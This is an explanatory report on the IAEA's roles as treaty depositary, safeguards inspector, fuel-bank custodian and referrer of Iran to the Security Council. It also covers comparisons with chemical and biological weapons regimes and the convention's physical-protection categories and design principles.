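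Political pressure from outside the treaty eventually helped bring the Amendment into force. At the 2012 Seoul summit, one of four that heads of government held on nuclear security, participants said they wanted the Amendment in force by 2014. They missed that date, but six states deposited their acceptances between 30 March and 1 April 2016, as leaders gathered in Washington for the last of these summits. Nicaragua and Uruguay followed on 8 April, bringing the total to 102 states. The Amendment entered into force thirty days later, on 8 May 2016.

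### Two texts in force at once

An amendment under Article 20 binds only the states that accept it. Fifty parties had not done so in May 2016, and the original text went on applying to them unchanged. The two memberships have grown at different speeds since:

| Date | Parties to the original convention | Parties to the Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 109 at most | Not yet adopted |
| May 2016 | 152 | 102 states and Euratom |
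| 2021 | 164 (September) | 126 (June) |
| 2025 | 165 | 138 |

The 2021 figures come from the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), the depositary's own status list, and from the NUS Centre for International Law's *Amendment to the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials*. The 2025 figures come from the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. Neither total seems to have changed by mid-2026. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* still listed 165 parties to the original convention, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed no acceptance of the Amendment after Mongolia's in April 2025.

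Twenty-seven parties are bound by the original text alone. They include Guatemala, Honduras, Lebanon and Sudan, although all four attended the conference that adopted the Amendment by consensus. Iraq joined the original convention in 2014 and has not accepted the Amendment. Zambia acceded to the original in November 2016, six months after the Amendment entered into force, and is still not listed as a party to the Amendment. Under the general law of treaties, the original text, agreed in 1979, governs relations between any of these states and a party to the Amendment, as between Lebanon and Mongolia.

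The Director General has openly campaigned for more states to join the convention and its Amendment. When the Amendment entered into force in 2016, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, credited the agency's efforts to encourage acceptance and urged the remaining parties to the convention to join. Rafael Grossi has said that everyone would benefit if all states joined both texts. The agency runs workshops, offers to help draft legislation and has begun to lobby members of parliament. A Mongolian official credited the agency's legal guidance and technical assistance for her country's acceptance, which came almost twenty years after Mongolia took part in the 2005 conference.

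Earlier UN Secretaries-General might have thought it improper for a depositary to invite states to join a treaty. The practice is easier to defend for the IAEA Director General, because the agency's members want better nuclear security, and it treats all states alike. But the same official invites a state to join, advises it on how to do so, and then checks whether its instrument is in order.

### Opting out of arbitration

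Article 17 gives the Director General no role in settling disputes over what the convention means. The states concerned must first negotiate. If that fails, any of them can demand arbitration or take the case to the International Court of Justice. If they cannot agree within six months on how to organise an arbitration, a party may ask the Court's president or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators.

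A state may declare when it joins that it does not accept one or both of these procedures. NTI names seventeen states that have done so, among them China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The United States opted out for disputes about the Amendment. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council have therefore opted out of being taken to court over at least part of the treaty. Euratom accepts only arbitration, because only states may be parties to cases before the Court.

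If a state opts out of the procedure, the other parties are not bound by it towards that state either. A state can withdraw its refusal at any time by notifying the depositary. This is simpler than dealing with disputed reservations under other treaties, because the parties agreed in advance on what a state may exclude and the depositary only has to record the choice.

Some states have tried to exclude more. Eritrea declared in 2020 that it was not bound by Article 7, which requires parties to make theft and other acts involving nuclear material criminal offences, or by Article 11 on extradition. In March 2021 it explained that it did intend to be bound by Article 7 and was mainly concerned about extradition.

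Azerbaijan went further when it accepted the Amendment on 31 March 2016, declaring that it would not apply the convention or the Amendment to Armenia. It added that it could not guarantee their implementation in Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts, which it then regarded as under Armenian occupation. Armenia called the declaration incompatible with the convention's object and purpose, and announced that it would not apply either text to Azerbaijan. Both states remain on the list of parties. This gap matters because Armenia has a nuclear power plant, and the two neighbours might one day need each other's help to recover stolen material.

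Azerbaijan's acceptance also counted towards the 102. Without it, the Amendment would have been one state short in April 2016, and no other state accepted until Kyrgyzstan did in late September. Armenia's objection reached the Director General on 11 May, three days after the Amendment had entered into force. If it had arrived a month earlier, he might have had to decide whether to count an instrument that another party rejects, a question the UN Secretary-General faced over the Genocide Convention in 1950. He could have followed the UN's later practice and counted Azerbaijan's acceptance, but the Amendment's entry into force would have depended on his decision.

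### The State of Palestine

The convention is open to "all States", a formula that has caused depositaries much difficulty. The State of Palestine acceded to the convention and the Amendment on 11 January 2018, and both took effect for it thirty days later. The UN General Assembly had made Palestine a non-member observer state in 2012, so the Director General could follow that political decision instead of making his own.

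Israel and the United States objected to Palestine's accession in statements dated 13 August 2018, arguing that Palestine is not a state and therefore could not join. Israel also cited its bilateral agreements with the Palestinians, and the United States said it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine. Canada's objection was broader, covering every present and future Palestinian accession to any treaty that Canada is party to and that has the same depositary. Canada recognised the State of Palestine in September 2025, so the reason it gave no longer holds, but the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the objection in spring 2026.

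Palestine stayed on the list despite the objections, which limit the obligations the three governments accept towards it but do not affect its relations with the other parties. When Syria joined in December 2019, it made a similar declaration about an existing party, stating that its accession did not amount to recognition of Israel. The depositary could circulate all four governments' views on who is a state without adopting any of them.

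The timing made the Director General's job easier because the Amendment was already in force. Before May 2016, its entry into force depended on the number of parties to the original convention, so a disputed accession to that convention could have changed how many ratifications the Amendment needed.

### Calling the review conferences

Article 16 required the Director General to convene a review conference five years after the original convention entered into force. Thirty-five parties met in Vienna from 29 September to 1 October 1992, according to NTI. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) dates this meeting to 1997, but NTI's date fits the five-year rule. A majority of the parties had to request any further conference, and NTI's history records no second conference on the original text.

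The Amendment set a new deadline for a conference. Amano acknowledged in May 2016 that, as depositary, he had to convene it within five years, by 2021. The parties' contact officials called in November 2017 for a planning meeting, which took place in December 2018 and approved a provisional timetable. Two expert meetings followed in 2019, and a preparatory committee met in December 2020 and again in February 2021. The pandemic delayed the conference to 28 March–1 April 2022.

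Much of that preparation went into procedure. The parties had to write rules for the conference and decide whether to admit non-parties, other international organisations, campaign groups and the nuclear industry. Neakrase, who works on nuclear policy at NTI, a non-profit that promotes nuclear security, argues that admitting outsiders helps, for example by letting non-parties hear how other governments overcame the obstacles to joining. The record since the 2005 amendment conference is consistent with this. Eight of the eighteen states that sent observers have since accepted the Amendment, including Nigeria in under two years and South Africa in 2024. But they may have sent observers because they were already interested.

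Holding another conference after 2022 again required a request from a majority of the parties. On 24 March 2022, four days before that year's conference opened, the United States sent the IAEA a joint proposal for further conferences. A majority of the parties to the Amendment asked that the next one be held within six years of the first. The agency scheduled it for 5 to 9 April 2027, almost as early as the five-year minimum interval allows.

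The conference had a date, but the Director General could not start preparing for it on his own initiative. Neakrase wrote in August 2025 that the agency needed direction from the parties first, and she urged them to give it at a meeting of contact officials that September. NTI's calendar instead lists that meeting on 15 and 16 December 2025, about sixteen months before the conference. The previous cycle reached the same stage more than three years before its conference. Neakrase thought the parties could save time by reusing the 2022 rules on procedure and participation, and spend that time on the threats that nuclear sites now face.

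At their 2027 conference, the parties will have to decide whether to request another. Neakrase considers such a request the most important result the conference could produce. She would like the parties to follow the example of NPT members, who decided in 1995 to hold review conferences regularly. If the parties neither request another conference nor agree to hold them regularly, the Director General will have no duty to convene one.

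## Keeping a treaty, inspecting, holding material and enforcing

A small legal office could handle Rafael Grossi's work as depositary of the physical protection convention. As head of the IAEA, he also runs an inspectorate that covers about 190 states and is responsible for a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. In September 2026 the agency's Board told him to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The legal basis for these other jobs is the agency's Statute and the safeguards agreements that states conclude with it. A state does not agree to any of them by joining the physical protection convention.

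### The inspector: how safeguards work

The NPT obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA sets out the details. At the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, which cover all the nuclear material in a country. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection only of specific facilities and items. The five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers volunteer facilities for inspection, and the agency selects some of them.

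The state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the design with the building, because a pipe or hatch missing from the drawings could be used to remove material.

Material accounting comes next, and it works much like a shop's stocktaking. The agency and the state divide each site into areas, and the operator records whatever enters or leaves each one. About once a year the operator measures everything present and compares the result with the books. The gap is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

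MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 850 kg. The books then show 250 kg. If the operator can find only 247 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A thief may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipework, or the scales may be slightly inaccurate.

To judge how much missing material matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also has a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of that much:

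| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less than a significant quantity to build a bomb. The strictest level of physical protection starts at a quarter of that quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. These lower thresholds are reasonable because a thief could combine material stolen from several sites.

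Accounting alone can't meet these goals at a large plant. One that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. They seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record activity in places such as spent fuel ponds between visits. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

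In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). It also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. Grossi said inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities and other locations (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify nuclear material*, 2026). That averages about ten days per location, though a large reprocessing plant needs far more time than a small research reactor.

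A comprehensive agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency usually gives a week's notice, or 24 hours where the material is more sensitive. It can request a special inspection elsewhere, but it cannot force its way in. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea. The government refused, and the following month it gave its first notice of withdrawal from the NPT.

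### The Additional Protocol

A larger gap had already appeared in Iraq, where inspectors checked what the government declared but had no right to enter other buildings nearby. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly.

The Board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must also report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuges and similar equipment, its fuel-cycle research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for access to these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

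The agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol. This conclusion means that the agency also found no sign of secret activity. In 2024 it drew the conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. It was still evaluating 61 others and could vouch only for the material they had declared. The total was again 75 in the following year's report, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. That is fewer than half the states the agency inspects.

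A state can go without a conclusion without being accused of anything. Ukraine could not get the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. Another 15 states got no conclusion at all in 2024 because they still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, a 1974 arrangement that spares countries with little or no nuclear material most safeguards procedures. The Board decided in 2005 that the old version was a weakness, but each state has to agree to replace its own.

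### The custodian: a store that stayed almost empty

The IAEA's founders expected it to hold nuclear material as well as inspect it. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA's Statute still allows this. Under Article IX, members may hand material over to the agency, which must protect it against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and must not let large amounts build up in any one country or region. Article XII also lets the agency require states under its safeguards to deposit plutonium and similar material beyond what they need for peaceful purposes, but it must return the material when they need it.

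In the agency's early years, the United States offered it 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but it hardly needed a store. Uranium proved plentiful, and suppliers preferred to sell directly to other governments because this gave them influence and let them set their own conditions. The agency occasionally acted as a broker, as when Japan obtained three tonnes of Canadian uranium through it in 1959.

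Governments later tried to put the deposit power into practice. From 1978 to 1982 an expert group in Vienna discussed an international store for plutonium, but its members could not agree on what counted as excess or on when an owner could take its plutonium back. A government that regards plutonium as future fuel, or as insurance, has little reason to give an international body control of it.

The agency finally became a custodian on a small scale in 2019, when the first uranium arrived at its bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. Donors gave $150 million to buy the fuel and run the bank for about twenty years. The first $50 million came from NTI, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments raise another $100 million.

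The bank is an insurer of last resort. A member state can buy from it only if:

- a political or other exceptional disruption has cut off the supply to its power plants, and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force;
- the agency's latest report found no diversion of its declared material, and the Board has no safeguards problem with it under consideration;
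- it pays the market price in advance.

The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions, which gives him more discretion than he has as a depositary. No state is known to have asked for fuel, so it is unclear whether the arrangement would work in a crisis. The bank may still be useful, since a reserve can reassure buyers without being used.

Even here the agency depends on its host. It owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it, and a Kazakh company operates the plant where it is stored. The uranium is also relatively harmless, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. States have given the IAEA custody of material they could do without, but have kept custody of their plutonium.

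### The enforcer: Iran and the Security Council

If inspectors find a breach, the Statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also withdraw assistance and ask for the return of material the agency has supplied, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. These penalties are little threat to a government with its own enrichment plants. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them.

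Iran has been through this procedure twice. The Board first reported Iran to the Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions. Wasil credits the pressure with starting the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

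The second case began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but this is probably a mistake, because a resolution the Board passed in June 2026 refers to Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance "over the past 12 months" (News, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026).

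Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month (IAEA 2026). Iran then suspended cooperation. It has since occasionally let inspectors into undamaged sites but has kept them out of the bombed ones.

Before the attacks, the agency knew how much enriched uranium Iran had. A year later it could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The agency considers the roughly 440 kg that Iran had enriched to 60% enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. Dividing the 264 kg of uranium-235 in that material by the significant quantity of 25 kg gives a similar figure, 10.6. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded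 Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to check any of this uranium for about seventeen months.

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In February 2026 Iran also told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). The European Union replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers quote Grossi as saying no technical obstacle remains. Danger at a ruined enrichment hall might justify a delay there, but it does not explain why Iran has not reported where the uranium is.

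On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda. They lost by 11 votes to 2 and could not use their vetoes because the decision was procedural. They could veto new sanctions, so observers have seen the referral as largely symbolic, according to NDTV's syndicated report *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* (2026).

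The Council's members disagree about which sanctions are in force. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the 2015 deal to restore the old measures after 30 days. They and the United States hold that six earlier resolutions are binding again (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). The United States argued in its *U.S. Statement* of November 2025 that Iran must suspend all enrichment and the IAEA must verify that it does. Russia, China and Iran answer that the move had no legal validity and that the Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee that should supervise the sanctions was paralysed when the IAEA referred Iran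 to the Council.

The first referral led to sanctions and the second to a meeting because Russia and China, which had supported sanctions twenty years earlier, had changed their position. The inspectors' evidence doesn't explain the difference. If anything, the facts were simpler in 2026, since nobody disputes that Iran is keeping inspectors out.

Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, notes that the bombing started less than 24 hours after the Board's resolution of June 2025, and asks whether the agency was providing political cover for it. The timing doesn't prove that the resolution caused the attack, but any government that expects a finding of non-compliance to lead to an attack will be less willing to show inspectors where its material is. The bombing also directly harmed verification, because inspectors lost track of the stockpile it was meant to deal with.

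In his report of 13 November, Grossi proposed that inspectors return in "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said his country will accept verification as part of a wider agreement. If that happens, an agreement between governments will have reopened the sites, as one did in 2015.

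### How other regimes divide the work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to the nuclear system. Its depositary is the UN Secretary-General, and its inspectors belong to a separate body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In 2023 they confirmed that the parties had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants.

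On paper, the OPCW has a stronger right of entry than the IAEA. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of the request. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. Once the team arrives, the state can take up to 108 hours to let it into the site itself, and may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

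No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a study of compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, argues that states don't use this right when the suspect has a powerful protector. That is plausible for Syria, which Russia protected, but states may also fear a retaliatory challenge or the embarrassment of finding nothing. In Syria, the OPCW relied on special investigation teams instead. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

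The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The convention has the same three depositaries as the NPT. One of them, the Soviet Union, broke the convention by running a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

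Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, so an inspector learns less from finding one than from finding a tank of nerve agent. In the absence of a protocol, the parties are supposed to exchange annual declarations, but many do not submit them. A handful of UN staff in Geneva support the parties' meetings.

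Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, which are sealed capsules of substances such as caesium-137. Someone could spread their contents with ordinary explosives, though they cannot fuel a nuclear explosion. The IAEA's code of conduct on their safety and security, approved in 2003, is not a treaty and has no depositary. More than 140 governments have written to the Director General promising to follow it, and he keeps a list of their letters. The procedure resembles joining a treaty, but it requires no ratification, creates no legal obligation and carries no penalty for ignoring the promise.

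The Security Council took the opposite approach in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to protect related materials. The UN Charter makes it binding on all members, so it took effect without ratification. The physical protection Amendment took eleven years to enter into force and still binds only some of the convention's parties. The drawbacks of the faster approach are that fifteen governments legislated for all the others, in terms as general as "appropriate effective" protection, and that the committee that follows up mostly reads states' reports on themselves.

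| Regime | Depositary | Standards | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection convention | IAEA Director General | Treaty text; IAEA guidance | None compulsory | National courts for offenders; arbitration or the International Court of Justice between states, with opt-outs |
| NPT | Russia, UK, US | Treaty text; safeguards agreements | IAEA | Referral by the IAEA Board to the Security Council |
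| Chemical Weapons Convention | UN Secretary-General | Treaty text and annexes | OPCW, with a right of challenge | OPCW suspends rights; serious cases go to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Russia, UK, US | Treaty text | None | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Code on radioactive sources | None; IAEA lists the promises | The code and IAEA guidance | None | None |
| Resolution 1540 | None | Security Council, in general terms | None; a committee reviews reports | Security Council |

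### One body or several?

Putting these jobs in one organisation has practical advantages. People who inspect enrichment plants know which rules operators can follow, so they can help those who write the standards. A single agency can also tie benefits to good conduct. The Kazakh fuel bank does this by selling only to states with a clean safeguards record, which the IAEA can check in its own files.

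Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly under 95% of the bilateral arrangements in their data, whereas 47% of the multilateral ones use an organisation's inspectors. Mutual inspection is manageable between two parties but would be chaotic among a hundred, and governments could more easily dismiss an unwelcome finding as a rival's accusation. The number of parties is therefore a reason to share an inspectorate, but not a reason to make it a depositary or custodian as well. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation rather than extra duties for the IAEA.

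Combining the jobs can damage trust. A government that asks for advice on guarding a reactor has to explain where the reactor is vulnerable, and it may say less to an adviser whose colleagues could report it to the Security Council. It can also put the depositary in an awkward position. Grossi invites all states to join the physical protection convention, including Iran, which has not joined and accuses his agency of serving its enemies. He could still process Iran's accession correctly if it decided to join, but his invitation is probably less persuasive than one from an office that has no dispute with Iran.

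Custody creates a more basic conflict, because if an agency owned large stocks of plutonium, its inspectors would have to check their own employer's records of the material. The Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, would have combined ownership, inspection and punishment in one authority, with no veto over the penalties. It did so because inspectors alone could not stop a state from seizing a plant and building bombs. No treaty since has created such an authority.

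A shared inspectorate that also helps to write the technical rules seems worth having, and custody should stay limited to material that owners have a reason to give up. Almost any state or organization can serve as depositary. Inspection and punishment are better kept separate, even though governments have separated them mainly to protect their own power. The Security Council has been deadlocked over Iran since the referral, but Grossi can still tell the Board every quarter which sites his inspectors have seen and which they have not. If the IAEA also had to decide the penalty, Iran's allies would have a stronger motive to block his reports.

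## What a duty of physical protection requires

A state that joins the physical protection convention promises to guard its nuclear material, prosecute people who steal such material and help other governments recover it. How much protection it must provide depends on which version it has accepted, because the original 1979 text sets protection levels only for international shipments.

### Shipments between countries

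The Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) defines an international shipment as beginning when material leaves the sender's facility and ending when it reaches the receiver's, so the lorry journeys at each end count as well as the sea crossing. Each party must ensure "as far as practicable" that nuclear material in these shipments is protected at the levels set out in Annex I. This duty covers material on the party's territory, and on ships and aircraft under its jurisdiction that are carrying it to or from that state.

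Article 4 also bars a party from exporting nuclear material until it has received assurances of Annex I protection for the journey. A party needs the same assurances before it imports from a country outside the convention, or lets a shipment between two such countries cross its land or use its ports. The state that obtains the assurances must notify the countries along the route in advance. This gives the convention some reach beyond its members, since a government that has not joined must still promise Annex I protection to trade nuclear material with one that has. But Article 4 does not specify what form an assurance takes or require anyone to check that the promised protection was provided.

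Annex I has three levels of protection, of which Category I is the strictest:

| Category | Storage during a journey | The journey itself |
|---|---|---|
| III | Area with controlled access | Sender, receiver and carrier plan the trip in advance and agree when, where and how responsibility changes hands |
| II | Physical barrier with few, controlled entrances; constant watch by guards or electronic devices | Same as Category III |
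| I | As for Category II, with access only for people who have passed a trustworthiness check, and guards in close contact with response forces | As for Category III, with constant escort and close contact with response forces |

These requirements are fairly minimal. Annex I does not specify the barrier's height or the number of escorts, and it does not require the escorts to be armed.

Annex II assigns material to a category by type and weight. The main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor are:

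| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
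| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

A can holding 2.2 kg of plutonium oxide contains about 1.94 kg of plutonium, since plutonium makes up about 88% of the powder's weight. That puts the can in Category II. Another 70 grams of powder would move it into Category I.

A crate of research reactor fuel with 30 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains 5.9 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category III. The same weight of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment would be in Category I, because it is easier to make a bomb from more highly enriched material.

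The last example is a spent fuel assembly from a power reactor, which holds very roughly 5 kg of plutonium. Annex II puts it in Category II because its radiation would badly injure anyone who tried to carry it off without heavy shielding. The radiation weakens as the fuel ages, and once the dose rate a metre from the unshielded fuel has fallen to 1 gray per hour, a footnote treats the fuel as if it had never been in a reactor. On a literal reading, its plutonium would then put it in Category I. Even at that rate, a person would need several hours to receive a dose likely to kill, which would not deter a thief who needs twenty minutes or does not expect to survive. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for revising the agency's guidance, mentions such doubts about "self-protection" as one reason for the previous revision.

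The negotiators could have covered more than transport, since the 1977 United States draft had "Nuclear Facilities, Material and Transports" in its title. The final text left domestic protection to each government, and the IAEA Bulletin (1985) still described it as "entirely within the domestic jurisdiction of States". A shipment was different because it could pass through several countries. The articles on crime and on recovering stolen material did apply to civilian material held domestically from the start, so stealing plutonium from a laboratory was a treaty offence even though the treaty set no standard for protecting the laboratory.

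### Protection at home and the twelve principles

The Amendment added facilities to the convention's title and a duty of domestic protection to its requirements. The central provision in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) is Article 2A, which requires each party to run a "physical protection regime". The regime must guard nuclear material against theft, find and recover missing material quickly, protect material and facilities against sabotage, and limit the radiation released if sabotage succeeds. Each state must also have a law for this purpose and an authority to carry it out.

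Sabotage means any deliberate act against a facility or material that could directly or indirectly endanger people or the environment through radiation. The definition does not depend on the method, so it would include a computer attack that shut down a reactor's cooling. A facility counts as a "nuclear facility" only if damage to it could release a significant amount of radiation or radioactive material. At the 2005 conference Paraguay proposed covering all radioactive material, including the sources that hospitals and factories use, but the other delegations thought this went well beyond the convention's scope.

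Article 2A then lists twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. Some of them address several bodies at once, so the table groups them by who does most of the work:

| Who | Principles | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| State | A, B, C, G, L | Take full responsibility for protection (A), including for shipments abroad until another state takes over (B); pass laws that provide for licensing, inspection and sanctions (C); base protection on a current evaluation of the threat (G); keep sensitive information confidential (L) |
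| Regulator | D, H, I | Have enough authority, money and staff, and be independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy (D); set requirements in proportion to the threat and the possible harm (H); require several layers of protection (I) |
| Operator | E, F, J, K | Bear the prime responsibility for protection on site (E); give priority to security in the whole organisation (F); check that the measures work as specified (J); prepare and rehearse emergency plans (K) |

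The state's own regulator carries out the inspection in Principle C. The sentence that makes protection entirely the state's responsibility appears in both Article 2 and Principle A, which suggests that governments cared a lot about nobody else having a say.

Parties must apply the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Some drafters had wanted a weaker duty to be "guided by" them, according to Maria de Lourdes Vez Carmona, the IAEA lawyer who was secretary to the negotiations, in an article available from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). The stronger wording had much more support and went into the treaty. Governments still have plenty of room to argue that a costly measure was not practicable. A state may also exempt material that it reasonably judges not to need such protection, given the material's type, quantity and attractiveness to thieves. Exempt material need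 only be protected according to "prudent management practice".

Under the amended convention, Annex I still applies only to international shipments. A government that sends plutonium abroad without an escort has clearly broken a rule. If it stores the same plutonium behind a poor fence at home, a critic would have to show that its physical protection regime as a whole was not "appropriate", which is much harder.

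### From a threat assessment to fences and guards

Many governments turn the threat evaluation in Principle G into a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, weapons, tools and vehicles, whether they can break into the site's computers, and whether an employee is helping them. Nilsson (2025), who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* that drawing it up is normally a national task with contributions from several agencies.

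The operator designs the site around this description. If the attackers may have a lorry bomb, vehicle barriers must be far enough from the reactor building to protect it from the blast. Their tools determine how strong a vault door must be, and their numbers determine how many armed responders the site needs. Because an employee could be hostile, the operator vets staff and never leaves one person alone with the most dangerous material.

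Guards do not have to stand at every door, but they do have to arrive before the attackers finish. Designers therefore compare two times:

time the attackers still need after the alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for the guards to arrive

Suppose thieves attack a plutonium store with an alarm at the start of each step. The times are invented:

| Step | Time it takes | Time the thieves still need when the alarm sounds |
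|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Cross the yard and break into the building | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Break open the vault | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Pack the plutonium and get out | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The control room needs one minute to check the cameras, and the guards need six to arrive. An alarm at the fence, the building or the vault therefore gives the guards enough time, but an alarm on the way out does not. Delay helps only after detection, so making the fence twice as hard to cut would not help the guards if it had no sensor.

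Saboteurs are harder to stop than thieves because they do not need to leave with anything. If they can do their damage as soon as the vault is open, an alarm at the vault gives the guards only six minutes, and they need seven. Suppose also that the alarms at the fence, building and vault detect an intruder with independent probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. The chance that thieves get past all three undetected is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. For saboteurs, only the fence and building alarms are early enough, and the chance that both miss them is 6%. The operator can make the vault alarm early enough by moving the guards closer or by fitting a door that takes longer to break.

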